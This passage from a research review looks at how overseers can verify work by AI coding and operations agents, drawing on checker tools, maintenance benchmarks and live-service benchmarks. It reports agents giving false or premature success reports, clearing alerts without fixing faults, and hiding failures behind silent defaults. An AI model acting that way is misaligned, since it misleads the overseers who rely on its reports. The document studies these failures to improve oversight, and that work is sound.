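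T2C missed five failures, all because of weaknesses in the tests. Either no test covered the violated guarantee, or a related test had no useful assertion or had steps too intertwined to generalise. In one of the five, an HBase table ignored a change to its settings. The researchers, who by then knew what to look for, wrote a short new test, and the checker derived from it caught the failure. Oathkeeper's rules caught three of the other four, so the two tools together would have detected 18 of the 20 failures.

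A false alarm rate of 1.5% can still produce many alarms. In a 30-minute run on ZooKeeper, T2C made 31,997 checks, and 403 of them failed without a real fault. Nearly all of these failures came from checkers derived from two tests, so a trial run before deployment should let developers remove the checkers that raise the most false alarms. T2C also found a new bug in a recent ZooKeeper release, in which temporary records never expired on some servers after a network problem.

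### FlyCatcher: checkers written by a language model

T2C analyses the structure of a test but not the meaning of its values. If a test adds the number 1 to an empty list and asserts that the list's length is 1, T2C may derive the rule that a list's length should equal the value added to it. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and uses a language model to avoid the mistake.

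FlyCatcher uses a language model to identify which operations in a test change the system's state, and then to write a checker that keeps its own small copy of that state. In one demonstration, the researchers took a ZooKeeper function that should list the records stored under another record and altered it to always return an empty list. ZooKeeper's existing tests still passed, because the relevant test adds a record, removes it and only then checks that the list is empty. FlyCatcher's checker updates its own list as live requests add and remove records, so it raised an alarm when the function returned an empty list after the first addition.

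FlyCatcher tries out each checker and sends any errors back to the model for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, it produced checkers for 334 of 400 tests from the same four systems. The researchers then ran each system's full test suite with the checkers switched on. They counted 300 checkers as correct, while the other 34, about one in ten, raised alarms on behaviour the tests accept. T2C produced 88 correct checkers from the same 400 tests. FlyCatcher's correction loop was essential, since only 48 checkers passed on the first attempt. Each checker cost about $0.60 on average.

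"Correct" here means that a checker raises no false alarm in the tests, which doesn't show that it would catch a fault. To measure that, Souza and colleagues planted small faults in ZooKeeper. The existing tests ran the altered code but missed 1,822 of the faults, and FlyCatcher's checkers caught 26 of those. This result is better than it sounds, because when the researchers inspected 30 of the missed faults, 18 didn't change the program's behaviour and the tests never triggered the other 12. T2C caught 5 of the same 26, but the researchers didn't run it on the faults that FlyCatcher had missed, so T2C could not have scored higher. They also didn't try FlyCatcher on the 20 real failures that T2C had been tested on.

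FlyCatcher raised almost no false alarms in runs of ZooKeeper and Cassandra that imitated live use. It added from 2.7% to running time on ZooKeeper to 40.3% on HBase. Souza and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits because they measured them on the tests that use the checked functions most.

### When the test is wrong

A checker generated from a test checks for whatever behavior the test asserts, even if that behavior is wrong. Suppose the agent maintaining the warehouse job also writes a test for its new error handler, and the test asserts that `fetch_orders` returns an empty list when the database fails. A tool like T2C could turn this test into a checker that runs every time the database fails. After the password change, the checker would run every ten minutes and pass. If the overseer later fixed the function to report the failure, the checker would raise an alarm.

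Oathkeeper could go wrong in a similar way, because it relies on correct labels for the buggy and repaired versions. Here the agent's records would label the crashing version as buggy, so Oathkeeper might infer that a failed fetch must be followed by a normal exit.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model writes tests of this kind. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests to three open-source libraries and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody fixed it, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

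The researchers also replayed each library's later history with the fault and its test in place. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests that had locked in a fault still did so. The method partly explains this, since nobody in the replay was trying to fix the fault. It is more worrying that the libraries' own tests seldom exposed the fault during the replay. They did so in 36% of cases for one library, but only 6% and 8% for the other two. Planted faults may differ from the mistakes agents make, and a stronger model might write better tests.

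Deriving checkers from such tests would make the imbalance worse. T2C requires a checker to pass in its own test, and FlyCatcher's developers used only passing tests. A test that expects faulty behavior can therefore become a checker, while a test that reveals the fault fails and is excluded. FlyCatcher hides the tested code from the model that writes the checker, so the model can't copy a fault from the code. But the model still sees the test, which may contain the same mistake. The results for all three tools come from tests in mature, widely used projects, so they don't show how often tests written by agents would carry faults into checkers.

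### Using tests older than the change

An overseer can avoid much of this problem by deriving checkers only from tests that existed before the agent's change. Those tests can't contain a mistake the agent had not yet made. They can also stay useful for years. The tests behind T2C's successful checkers were on average 3.9 years older than the failures they caught. Most of the 109 failures violated guarantees that dated from the first stable release, so old tests cover much of what tends to go wrong. For the shop, a test from before the change might assert that a customer's order appears in the warehouse's list. A checker derived from that test would raise an alarm soon after the password change.

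This works only if the old tests survive. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests that involved coding agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them, from the same 391 Java projects. After adjusting for the size of the change, pull requests with agents were more likely to add tests. Their odds of modifying existing tests were 24% to 30% lower, and their odds of deleting them were 23% to 49% lower. So agents do not seem to be removing old tests on a large scale, at least in work that people have accepted.

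Tests do sometimes need to change, however. Milanese and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed although they no longer checked the updated behaviour. A checker derived from such an outdated test would also keep passing, so an overseer could mistake it for protection.

Old checkers can also fail because of how they read the system's state. The ZooKeeper checker calls ZooKeeper's own `exists` function to check whether a record is gone. If an agent changes that function to return "no" whenever a lookup fails, as it did with the empty list of orders, the checker will pass even when the record is still there. FlyCatcher's separate copy of the state offers some protection when something should exist, because an empty reply then contradicts the copy.

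Old tests don't cover features the agent added later, so someone has to specify what those features should do, preferably someone who has not seen the agent's code. Deliberate changes to existing features can also make an old checker raise false alarms. If the shop starts holding large orders for a fraud check, the old checker will report every held order as missing. Somebody then has to decide whether to change the checker or the code. If the overseer leaves that decision to the agent, the agent can remove a checker that has found a real fault in its work.

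## Coding agents that build on their own earlier changes

Old tests protect a system only if it keeps passing them after every later change. An agent that maintains a system may make hundreds of changes, each building on the last, so several research groups have asked whether the code gets worse as changes accumulate.

Code could degrade in two ways as an agent builds on its own earlier changes. It could become untidy, with copied blocks and overgrown functions that make each later change harder to get right even though everything still works, which programmers call technical debt. Or an early change could be wrong, and later changes could build on the mistake. An overseer can measure untidiness by scanning the code, but has to test the software to find broken behaviour.

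### The same task from two starting points

If an agent fails the third task in a series, the task may be hard or the code it inherited may be bad. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these explanations with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. It contains 100 episodes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three real changes, such as a bug fix followed by two new features, and works like this:

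1. The agent does the first task on the project's original code.
2. It does the second task twice, once on code that contains the developers' version of the first change and once on code that contains its own version.
3. It does the third task twice in the same way, on top of either the developers' two changes or its own two.
4. After each task, hidden tests check the new behaviour and the behaviour that earlier tasks asked for.

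Every task starts in a fresh session, so the agent has its earlier code but no memory of writing it. The researchers applied the developers' changes in order and kept an episode only if the earlier tests still passed, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails when the agent works on its own code, the agent's code caused the failure.

Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models each, and got results from both starting points on 1,996 later tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is an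 unlikely explanation for the gap.

The gap widened to 14.0 points when the earlier tests also had to pass. The table uses this stricter standard and splits the tasks by the state of the code the agent had left behind.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Tasks | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
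| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

About two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests (second row). Pan and colleagues call these inherited test failures. Most are probably not regressions, because the behaviour never worked. For the second task, the only earlier tests are those from the first task, and the agents had passed those in just 43% or so of cases.

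Only 1.9% of the tasks that started from such code ended with all tests passing. This is partly because passing all tests required the agent to repair a fault that nobody had mentioned, as well as do the new task. But the agent also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often than when it started from the developers' code.

When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The last row leaves out tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already completed by accident. On the remaining tasks, agents still did 2.7 points better on their own code, though the 95% confidence interval (−0.5 to +6.1) is consistent with no difference. These tasks were easier, since agents starting from the developers' code also had a higher success rate, so the result may not hold for hard ones.

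### How one mistake becomes two

One episode comes from `python_unidiff`, a library that reads diffs, which are text files listing the changes between two versions of a file. The library could already read a diff from an open file. The first task was to add a function, `from_string`, that reads one from a piece of text. In simplified form, the developers wrote:

```
def from_string(cls, data):
    return cls(StringIO(data))
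```

`StringIO` makes a piece of text behave like an open file, so the rest of the library handles it as before. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote this instead:

```
def from_string(cls, data):
    return cls(data.splitlines())
```

This looks equivalent but isn't, because `splitlines` removes the line-break character at the end of each line, while reading lines from an open file keeps it. The hidden tests failed, and the agent never learned of the failure.

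The second task was to let users pass text directly to the library's main class. The agent used `StringIO` when it started from the developers' code, and its solution passed. When it started from its own code, it reused the line-splitting approach already there. Following a project's existing approach is usually sensible, but this one was the agent's own mistake, so the new feature failed for the same reason as the old one, which remained broken.

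The same thing could happen in the online shop. If the overseer asks for a daily sales report, the agent may well reuse `fetch_orders`, and the report will show no sales whenever the database refuses the password.

In 38% of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain, the code ran but gave wrong results. In another 28%, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A further 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures. Some failures in this last group may be less serious, since a hidden test can fail because the agent chose a different interface from the developers. But when Pan and colleagues counted only the failures where code ran and gave wrong results, the share of new tasks that agents solved was still 4.4 percentage points lower.

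Most of the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines of code, and a typical change by the developers touched 17 lines. The history was also short, at three tasks. The models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were not the strongest available in October 2026. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so the study covers maintenance in which nobody adds a test for each finished task. Adding those tests would give the agent a chance to notice its failures.

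### Longer series and stronger models

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* addresses two of these limits. It gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 series of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. On average, the models ended 51% of the series with a fully working project. Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%.

The study also compared agents starting from their own earlier code with agents starting from the developers' code. When the earlier work had passed its tests, agents scored only about one point lower on average on their own code. When an earlier request had failed unnoticed, the next one failed 9 to 19 points more often than the same request did from the developers' code. Only 14% to 33% of failing tests ever passed again. The pattern from SWE-Maintain therefore holds for stronger models and longer series.

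The pattern also holds outside Python. Wang and colleagues tested agents on FeatureArc, a benchmark that covers four programming languages. Agents passed the tests for a new stage 70.2% of the time after a successful stage but only 22.6% after a failed one. The gap remained, at 72.6% versus 29.0%, when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, which controls for some features being harder than others.

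Agents can also cause regressions, though estimates of how often vary widely. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models develop real Python projects towards a later version over up to 20 rounds. The starting and later versions were on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote requirements, and another changed the code. Most models broke at least one passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks.

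FeatureArc's figure is much lower. Among runs in which every stage had passed its own tests for new behaviour, 7.3% ended with part of the feature broken.

The studies measured breakage differently. SWE-CI counts any break in any round, even if the agents later repair it, and instructs agents not to run tests. FeatureArc lets agents run tests and counts only damage that remains at the end of a successful run. In *BOBA*, where agents could also run tests, a passing test broke at some point in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model.

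Even the *BOBA* figures are compatible with a low risk per change. If each request has the same probability p of breaking something, the chance of at least one break in 20 requests is 1 − (1 − p)^20. This chance is 23% when p is only about 1.3%, and 43% when p is about 2.8%. An overseer who inspects a few changes could easily see no regression and conclude that the agent doesn't cause any.

SWE-CI gives weak evidence that regressions become more frequent but smaller as work continues. They became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, and the share of tests that each regression broke shrank for 11. If the trend is real, it makes regressions harder to detect, because a fault that breaks two tests is easier to overlook than one that breaks fifty.

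### Whether untidy code does the damage

Agents' code does become untidier. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend them through a total of 196 checkpoints. They measured what they call structural erosion, which is the concentration of complexity in a few overgrown functions. Each function f has a mass of

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f),

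where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a CC above 10.

In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its cyclomatic complexity (CC) rose from 13 to 92. Its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical blocks of code, although one shared helper function would have been enough.

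Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human-written projects they examined. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 human-written projects and 2.3 times as verbose, with more of it duplicated or needlessly long. The comparison is loose because the agents were writing small programs from scratch, while most of the human projects were established. SWE-CI compared solutions to the same tasks, and all 20 models scored worse than the developers on a standard index of maintainability, although most did better on surface matters such as naming and line length.

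However, erosion barely predicted failure. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was also weak, at 0.167. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid such patterns, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Earlier mistakes mattered much more. With its ordinary instructions, GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but it passed both the new tests and those from earlier checkpoints at only 14.8%. About half of its apparent successes were therefore in programs that failed at least one older test. The same pattern appeared in SWE-Maintain.

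The evidence on cost is less consistent. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from start to finish, though later checkpoints may simply be harder. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), another benchmark of long-running development, also reports that agents spend increasing effort on rework and error recovery. In SWE-Maintain, agents that succeeded from both starting points used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text that models process) on their own code. Three small changes may be too few for untidy code to increase token use much.

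*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents' code can be worse to build on even when it passes its tests. Its method, CodeThread, removes the bodies of some functions from a project and has an agent rewrite them until the existing tests pass. An agent then attempts a real follow-up task, once on the rewritten code and once on the original human code. The experiments covered four models on tasks from four benchmarks spanning ten languages.

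Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on tasks from professional projects. No run was repeated and some groups were very small, so the individual figures are rough.

Changes in how the rewritten functions checked inputs or handled errors partly explained the drop, but the usual measures of complexity and length didn't. Patel and colleagues looked at follow-up tasks that succeeded on only one of the two versions. The odds that this was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the agent's rewrite had changed input checks or error handling. In a typical change, the human code raises an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code silently substitutes a default. The warehouse job's empty list is an example.

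This explains only a minority of the failures. A model acting as judge traced the failing test to the changed behaviour in about a fifth of the cases it examined, and found no connection in about three-quarters. Still, the only specific cause the researchers identified is a difference in behaviour that the existing tests did not check.

CodeThread therefore conflicts less with SWE-Maintain and *BOBA* than it first appears to. It also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In *BOBA*, three of the eleven models compared still did 3 to 4 points worse on their own correct code, so a small penalty may remain for some models. Together, the studies indicate that most of the damage comes from broken behaviour, while untidy code seems mainly to raise costs, at least over the short histories tested so far.

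### Why a passing test suite may not be enough

To catch inherited mistakes and regressions, somebody has to retest all earlier behaviour after every change. In FeatureArc, a quarter of the runs that passed the tests for their last stage failed tests of the whole feature.

Many teams already run the tests stored with the code (the visible test suite) after every change. But the suite may have no test for what an earlier task added, or its only test for it may share the agent's mistake. In the `python_unidiff` case, a test that only counted the lines in the text would have passed.

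Wang and colleagues found that such tests reveal little. When an agent's own last test run passed, its work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agents attributed the failure to something unrelated or older. Running the same test on the code from before their change would have settled the question, but they had done so in only 23 of those 321 stages.

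Even a good test suite covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test. In another SWE-Maintain episode, the agent had to make `parse_crontab`, a scheduling library, work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The project's developers had defined a replacement for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The developers' later code then used `xrange` elsewhere in the file, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version. This happened partly because the experiment combined the agent's change with code written for the developers' version, but the same thing can happen whenever people and agents work on one project.

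It is safer to keep a test for every finished task, have someone other than the agent write it, and run all the tests after each change, outside the agent's control. Some teams also hide these tests from the agent, a practice known as hidden scenarios. With this approach, a series of n tasks requires n(n + 1)/2 runs of a task's tests instead of n, or 210 instead of 20 for 20 tasks. This is usually practical with automated tests, but may not be with manual checks.

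The agent should receive the verification result before it starts the next task. In *BOBA*, telling the agent once that verification had failed and giving it one attempt at repair raised the share of series that ended in a fully working project from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been correct all along. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

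The check doesn't have to be perfect. In a trial with two of the models, wrongly rejecting one correct change in ten lowered the share of completed series by at most two percentage points. The repairs also need checking, because across the ten models, adding a repair attempt after each failure raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of series in which a previously passing test broke.

These experiments all tested stored code in a controlled environment, so they can't show how long a broken feature would go unnoticed in a running service, or whether an agent responsible for that service would find it.

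## Agents that operate live services

AI agents also operate running services, work that engineers call site reliability engineering (SRE). When an alert arrives, the agent inspects the service for the cause, changes something and reports that it has fixed the problem. An overseer who did not watch the repair needs a way to check that it worked, because if the report is false, the fault remains and people stop looking for it.

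An agent's own report that it fixed a fault is the weakest evidence of a repair. An agent can also clear an alert without repairing anything, so a cleared alert is not proof either, even though it comes from the monitoring system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ITBench, an earlier set of test incidents. A script that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because the restarts clear the alert while the defect remains.

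Other status signals have the same weakness. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity no longer matched the central registry and clients could not fetch data. Some agents stopped when the registry showed the server as "approved", without checking the registered key, which was still the old one.

### Judging a repair from the live system

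SREGym, a set of 90 problems, checks an agent's repairs instead of relying on its claim of success. It runs cloud applications under simulated user traffic and plants faults in them, from wrong settings to failing disks. The agent submits a written diagnosis and later announces that it has finished the repair. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the system has recovered, using evidence such as the share of user requests that succeed.

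A program can't check a written diagnosis in this way. SREGym has a language model compare it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time.

Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest diagnosis rate, 72.6%. Stratus, an agent designed for site reliability engineering, had the highest repair rate, 78.5%, with the same model. Claude Code most often diagnosed and repaired the problem correctly in the same run, at 60.7%, but this rate fell to 28.2% on the 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked.

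When agents misdiagnosed a fault, they still repaired it in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent. Some saw that the failure persisted and kept trying. Others recognized the symptom and applied a familiar remedy. In both cases the service recovers, but an overseer who relies on the diagnosis learns the wrong cause.

A recovered service can also still contain part of the fault. In one SREGym problem, a service under heavy load allows very little time for each request, and callers retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. Engineers call this a metastable failure. SREGym's problems of this type combine a bad setting with a tight limit on computing resources. Agents sometimes restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the programs, but no agent identified how the two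 causes interacted. The limit produces no errors by itself, so it probably stayed in place after most of these repairs.

### A stream of overlapping faults

In SREGym, the agent gets one incident at a time and is told that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the agent in charge of a service for about 90 minutes while faults keep occurring. The agent has to work out from the alerts how many problems there are and which to deal with first.

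SRE-Marathon uses three applications (two online shops and a train-ticket service), each made up of 11 to 41 smaller services. A run injects about 60 of the 700 faults in its catalogue over an hour, at an increasing rate, and then continues for half an hour without new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once. Its 44 alert rules cover symptoms such as failed requests, slow responses and restarts. Every two minutes, the benchmark starts the agent with the full alert history and its own saved notes, and gives it up to 110 seconds to act.

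Some faults arrive as ordinary code changes. Tian and colleagues wrote these by hand, each as a plausible improvement based on a mistaken assumption. One adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects valid prices below one dollar. Every faulty change passes the service's unit tests and lint checks, which are automatic scans for suspicious code. The agent can roll the service back to its previous version or write and deploy a patch.

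### What counts as a repair

SRE-Marathon ignores the agent's own report when it decides whether a fault is repaired. It applies these conditions:

1. The agent must act on a service within the fault's reach, meaning the faulty service or one that the fault can affect through their connections.
2. It must complete the action while the fault is still active. The benchmark removes each fault after a while, and that removal never counts as a repair.
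3. The fault's symptom check, an automatic test for that particular failure, must return to healthy.
4. The symptom check must stay healthy until the benchmark removes the fault.

If the symptom check never failed, the benchmark instead verifies that the agent corrected the faulty code or setting.

Tian and colleagues illustrate the rule with four invented faults, of which only the first counts as repaired. The agent rolls back the first service, and that service's symptom check recovers and stays healthy. The agent restarts the second service, which recovers and then fails again. The third recovers only when the benchmark removes the fault. The fourth never shows a symptom, and nothing confirms that the agent corrected the cause.

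A cleared alert could have misled an overseer about the second and third faults. For example, if an agent restarts a server one minute before the benchmark removes the fault, the alert clears and the agent has good reason to think its restart worked. This also happens outside benchmarks, when a network problem passes or a colleague fixes the cause.

The rule can't prove that the action caused the recovery, since it only requires the recovery to follow the action. It also depends on what the symptom check tests. In the warehouse example, the agent's change stopped the crashes for good, so it would have met all four conditions if the check had tested only for crashes. A check that placed a test order and looked for it at the warehouse would have exposed the change the next time the database failed. SRE-Marathon planted its faults, so it could include a suitable check for each one, but the overseer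 of a real service has to decide what to test without knowing the fault.

### Many diagnoses, few repairs

The benchmark scores three stages. Correlation means that the agent linked an alert caused by the fault to an incident, localization that it named the responsible service and the faulty item, and repair that it met the conditions above. If a, b and c are 1 for each stage the agent completed and 0 otherwise, a fault earns

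(a + ab + abc) / 3.

The total score is the average score across all faults, multiplied by 100. It is halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, but no agent did. An agent that correlated and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. Nine used a language model, and they ran each of these with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows selected results, averaged over the three applications.

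| Method | Model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ORBIT | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

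Keep-agent, which had the best total, groups most alerts by fixed rules and calls the model once per turn for a diagnosis and a plan. Runbook uses no model. It looks up each alert in a table and performs the listed action, such as a restart, yet it had the highest repair rate of all ten methods, equivalent to about four faults over three runs.

The agents mostly acted on the right service but chose the wrong remedy. A general-purpose agent called ReAct, running on Kimi K2.5, took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that it never repaired. As faults accumulated, agents wrote many more incident reports but acted only slightly more often. ReAct's reports rose from about 4 per turn to 36.

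Runbook's reports of success can be misleading because it marks an incident as resolved whenever its action runs without an error, whether or not the fault was repaired. Only four of its 179 actions reached a fault that later counted as repaired, so nearly all of its "resolved" marks lacked support from system evidence. Tian and colleagues don't give a count of false reports by the AI agents.

Automatic repairs can also do harm, as happened on Azure's storage servers. With Runbook in charge, users had 11% more failed or slow requests than in a run where nobody intervened. But this measure is too noisy to be conclusive. ORBIT never changed anything in the system, yet users had 7% fewer failed or slow requests when it ran with Kimi K2.5 than with no agent.

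### How much the clock explains

Each fault lasts only four to twelve minutes, and the agent gets a turn every two. That allows two to six turns per fault. Most alert rules wait a minute before firing, so an agent may have only one full turn to respond to the alert for a four-minute fault. The repair must then take effect before the benchmark removes the fault. For the methods that repaired anything, the median time from injection to repair was about 7 to 13 minutes. (Some faults lasted longer than planned because the schedule waits while the benchmark deploys its changes.)

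The effect shows in two runs with the same type of fault, a service set to use a faulty software image. Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began. The service recovered and stayed healthy, so the repair counted. Claude Code also identified the right service, but it first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It then rolled the service back, which would have satisfied an overseer of a real service, but the benchmark removed the fault two minutes later, before the repair could take effect.

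Tian and colleagues also ran shorter tests in which faults stayed active until the end. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of the faults when there were five and 18.3% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. The short tests also differed in other ways, including the faults drawn and the time between turns, so they don't separate the effect of the time limit from that of the workload. But they do show that the near-zero repair rates in the full runs understate what the agent can fix when it has time.

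Time limits don't explain all the failures. In the ten-fault tests, where no fault expired, the most common outcome was still an action on the faulty service that failed to repair it, at 56% of faults. For silent degradation, failed repairs matter more than speed. A silent fault may last for months, so an agent has plenty of time to respond, but if it believes a wrong remedy worked, the fault can remain for months more.

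### Stronger models and repairs that do not last

The models in these two studies are well behind the strongest of late 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Luna as the low-cost model in a family whose flagship is Sol. Kimi K2.7 Code and K3 had already followed Kimi K2.5 when Gao and colleagues ran their tests. In those tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced SREGym's best results, averaged 52.6%, while the newer Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in the same software.

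*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Agents had an hour for each incident in its 20 tasks, so time pressure was much lower than in SRE-Marathon. The best configuration succeeded in 64.3% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% over all its settings, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model from the same family as Luna. Newer models would therefore probably do better on SRE-Marathon too.

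Incident-Arena checks repairs more strictly than SRE-Marathon does. After the agent stops, the benchmark sends fresh traffic through the service for three minutes and measures failed requests and delays. A second set of checks restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also tests whether the agent damaged data or changed settings outside its permitted scope.

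The service passed the traffic test in 2,129 of 3,000 runs, but 990 of those runs failed the second set of checks. An overseer who had watched only the traffic would have accepted those 990. Some of these failures may be harmless, since an agent could fail for changing a setting that the task's designers had not listed. But in 782 of all the failed runs, the agent's change did not survive a restart or the next trigger. Gao and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap, with agents passing 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last.

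Agents also declared success too early. In 340 runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution and broke no safety rule, but stopped before the service had recovered. Sometimes a backlog of messages was still draining. More often, the fault had left duplicated or inconsistent records that the agent still had to clean up. Giving the models more time to reason helped little. Across eight models, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

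An agent's own test of a repair can mislead it, even when the test is honest. Fu and colleagues built a variant of one task in which a hidden process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved because a test write to the database had succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. The benchmark's traffic test rejected all 11 reports. This was one agent on an artificial task, but the remedy applies generally. Someone other than the agent should test the repair for longer than the fault's usual cycle, and again after a restart. On a live service, the restart may have to wait for a period of low traffic or be done on a spare copy.

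### Faults that raise no alert

All of this assumes that somebody or something has noticed the fault. Tian and colleagues added a code or configuration change to SRE-Marathon's catalogue only if it caused at least four server errors a minute, at least ten new error messages a minute, or a restart. The warehouse job would have failed this screening because it logs "0 orders to send" and exits normally.

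An agent in SRE-Marathon could still find a fault that raises no alert, since it gets a turn every two minutes regardless of alerts and can read logs, metrics and source code. But a fault adds to the agent's score only if the agent has linked one of the fault's alerts to an incident, so finding and fixing a fault with no alert would add nothing. The agent also has no tool for adding an alert rule that would catch the fault next time. Tian and colleagues suggest letting agents extend the monitoring in future versions, while leaving the alerts they add out of the scoring.

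## Claude Code's loss of quality in spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in March and April 2026, but the faults raised no alert and the company's tests kept passing. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic could explain why. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Live | Purpose | Effect |
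|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten waits so long that the program looked frozen | Less careful work |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Make idle sessions cheaper and faster to resume | Forgetful, repetitive work, because of a bug |
| A prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

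All three changes were in the program around the model, which controls what the model receives and how long it can reason. The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for 12 days, and the length limit was added six days after the bug was fixed. Each change affected a different set of users, so the combined effect looked from outside like a general, erratic decline.

The effort setting was a misjudgement rather than a bug. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results much faster, and the company thought users would prefer that. It announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Claude Code's developers conceded on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that they should have anticipated this.

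### How much of Claude Code Claude writes

Claude Code is an agent-maintained system. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that it wrote about 90% of its own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). By June, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, put the figure at 100% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company-wide figure at more than 80% in May 2026, counting only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Claude also reviews nearly every change before a person approves it.

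However, the April account does not identify who or what wrote the faulty changes. The 90% figure makes it plausible that Claude wrote the caching code, but a share of all lines doesn't establish who wrote a particular change. The effort setting and the length limit were also product decisions, regardless of who implemented them. The case can therefore show how faults escape detection in an agent-maintained system, but not whether agents cause more of them.

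### The caching bug

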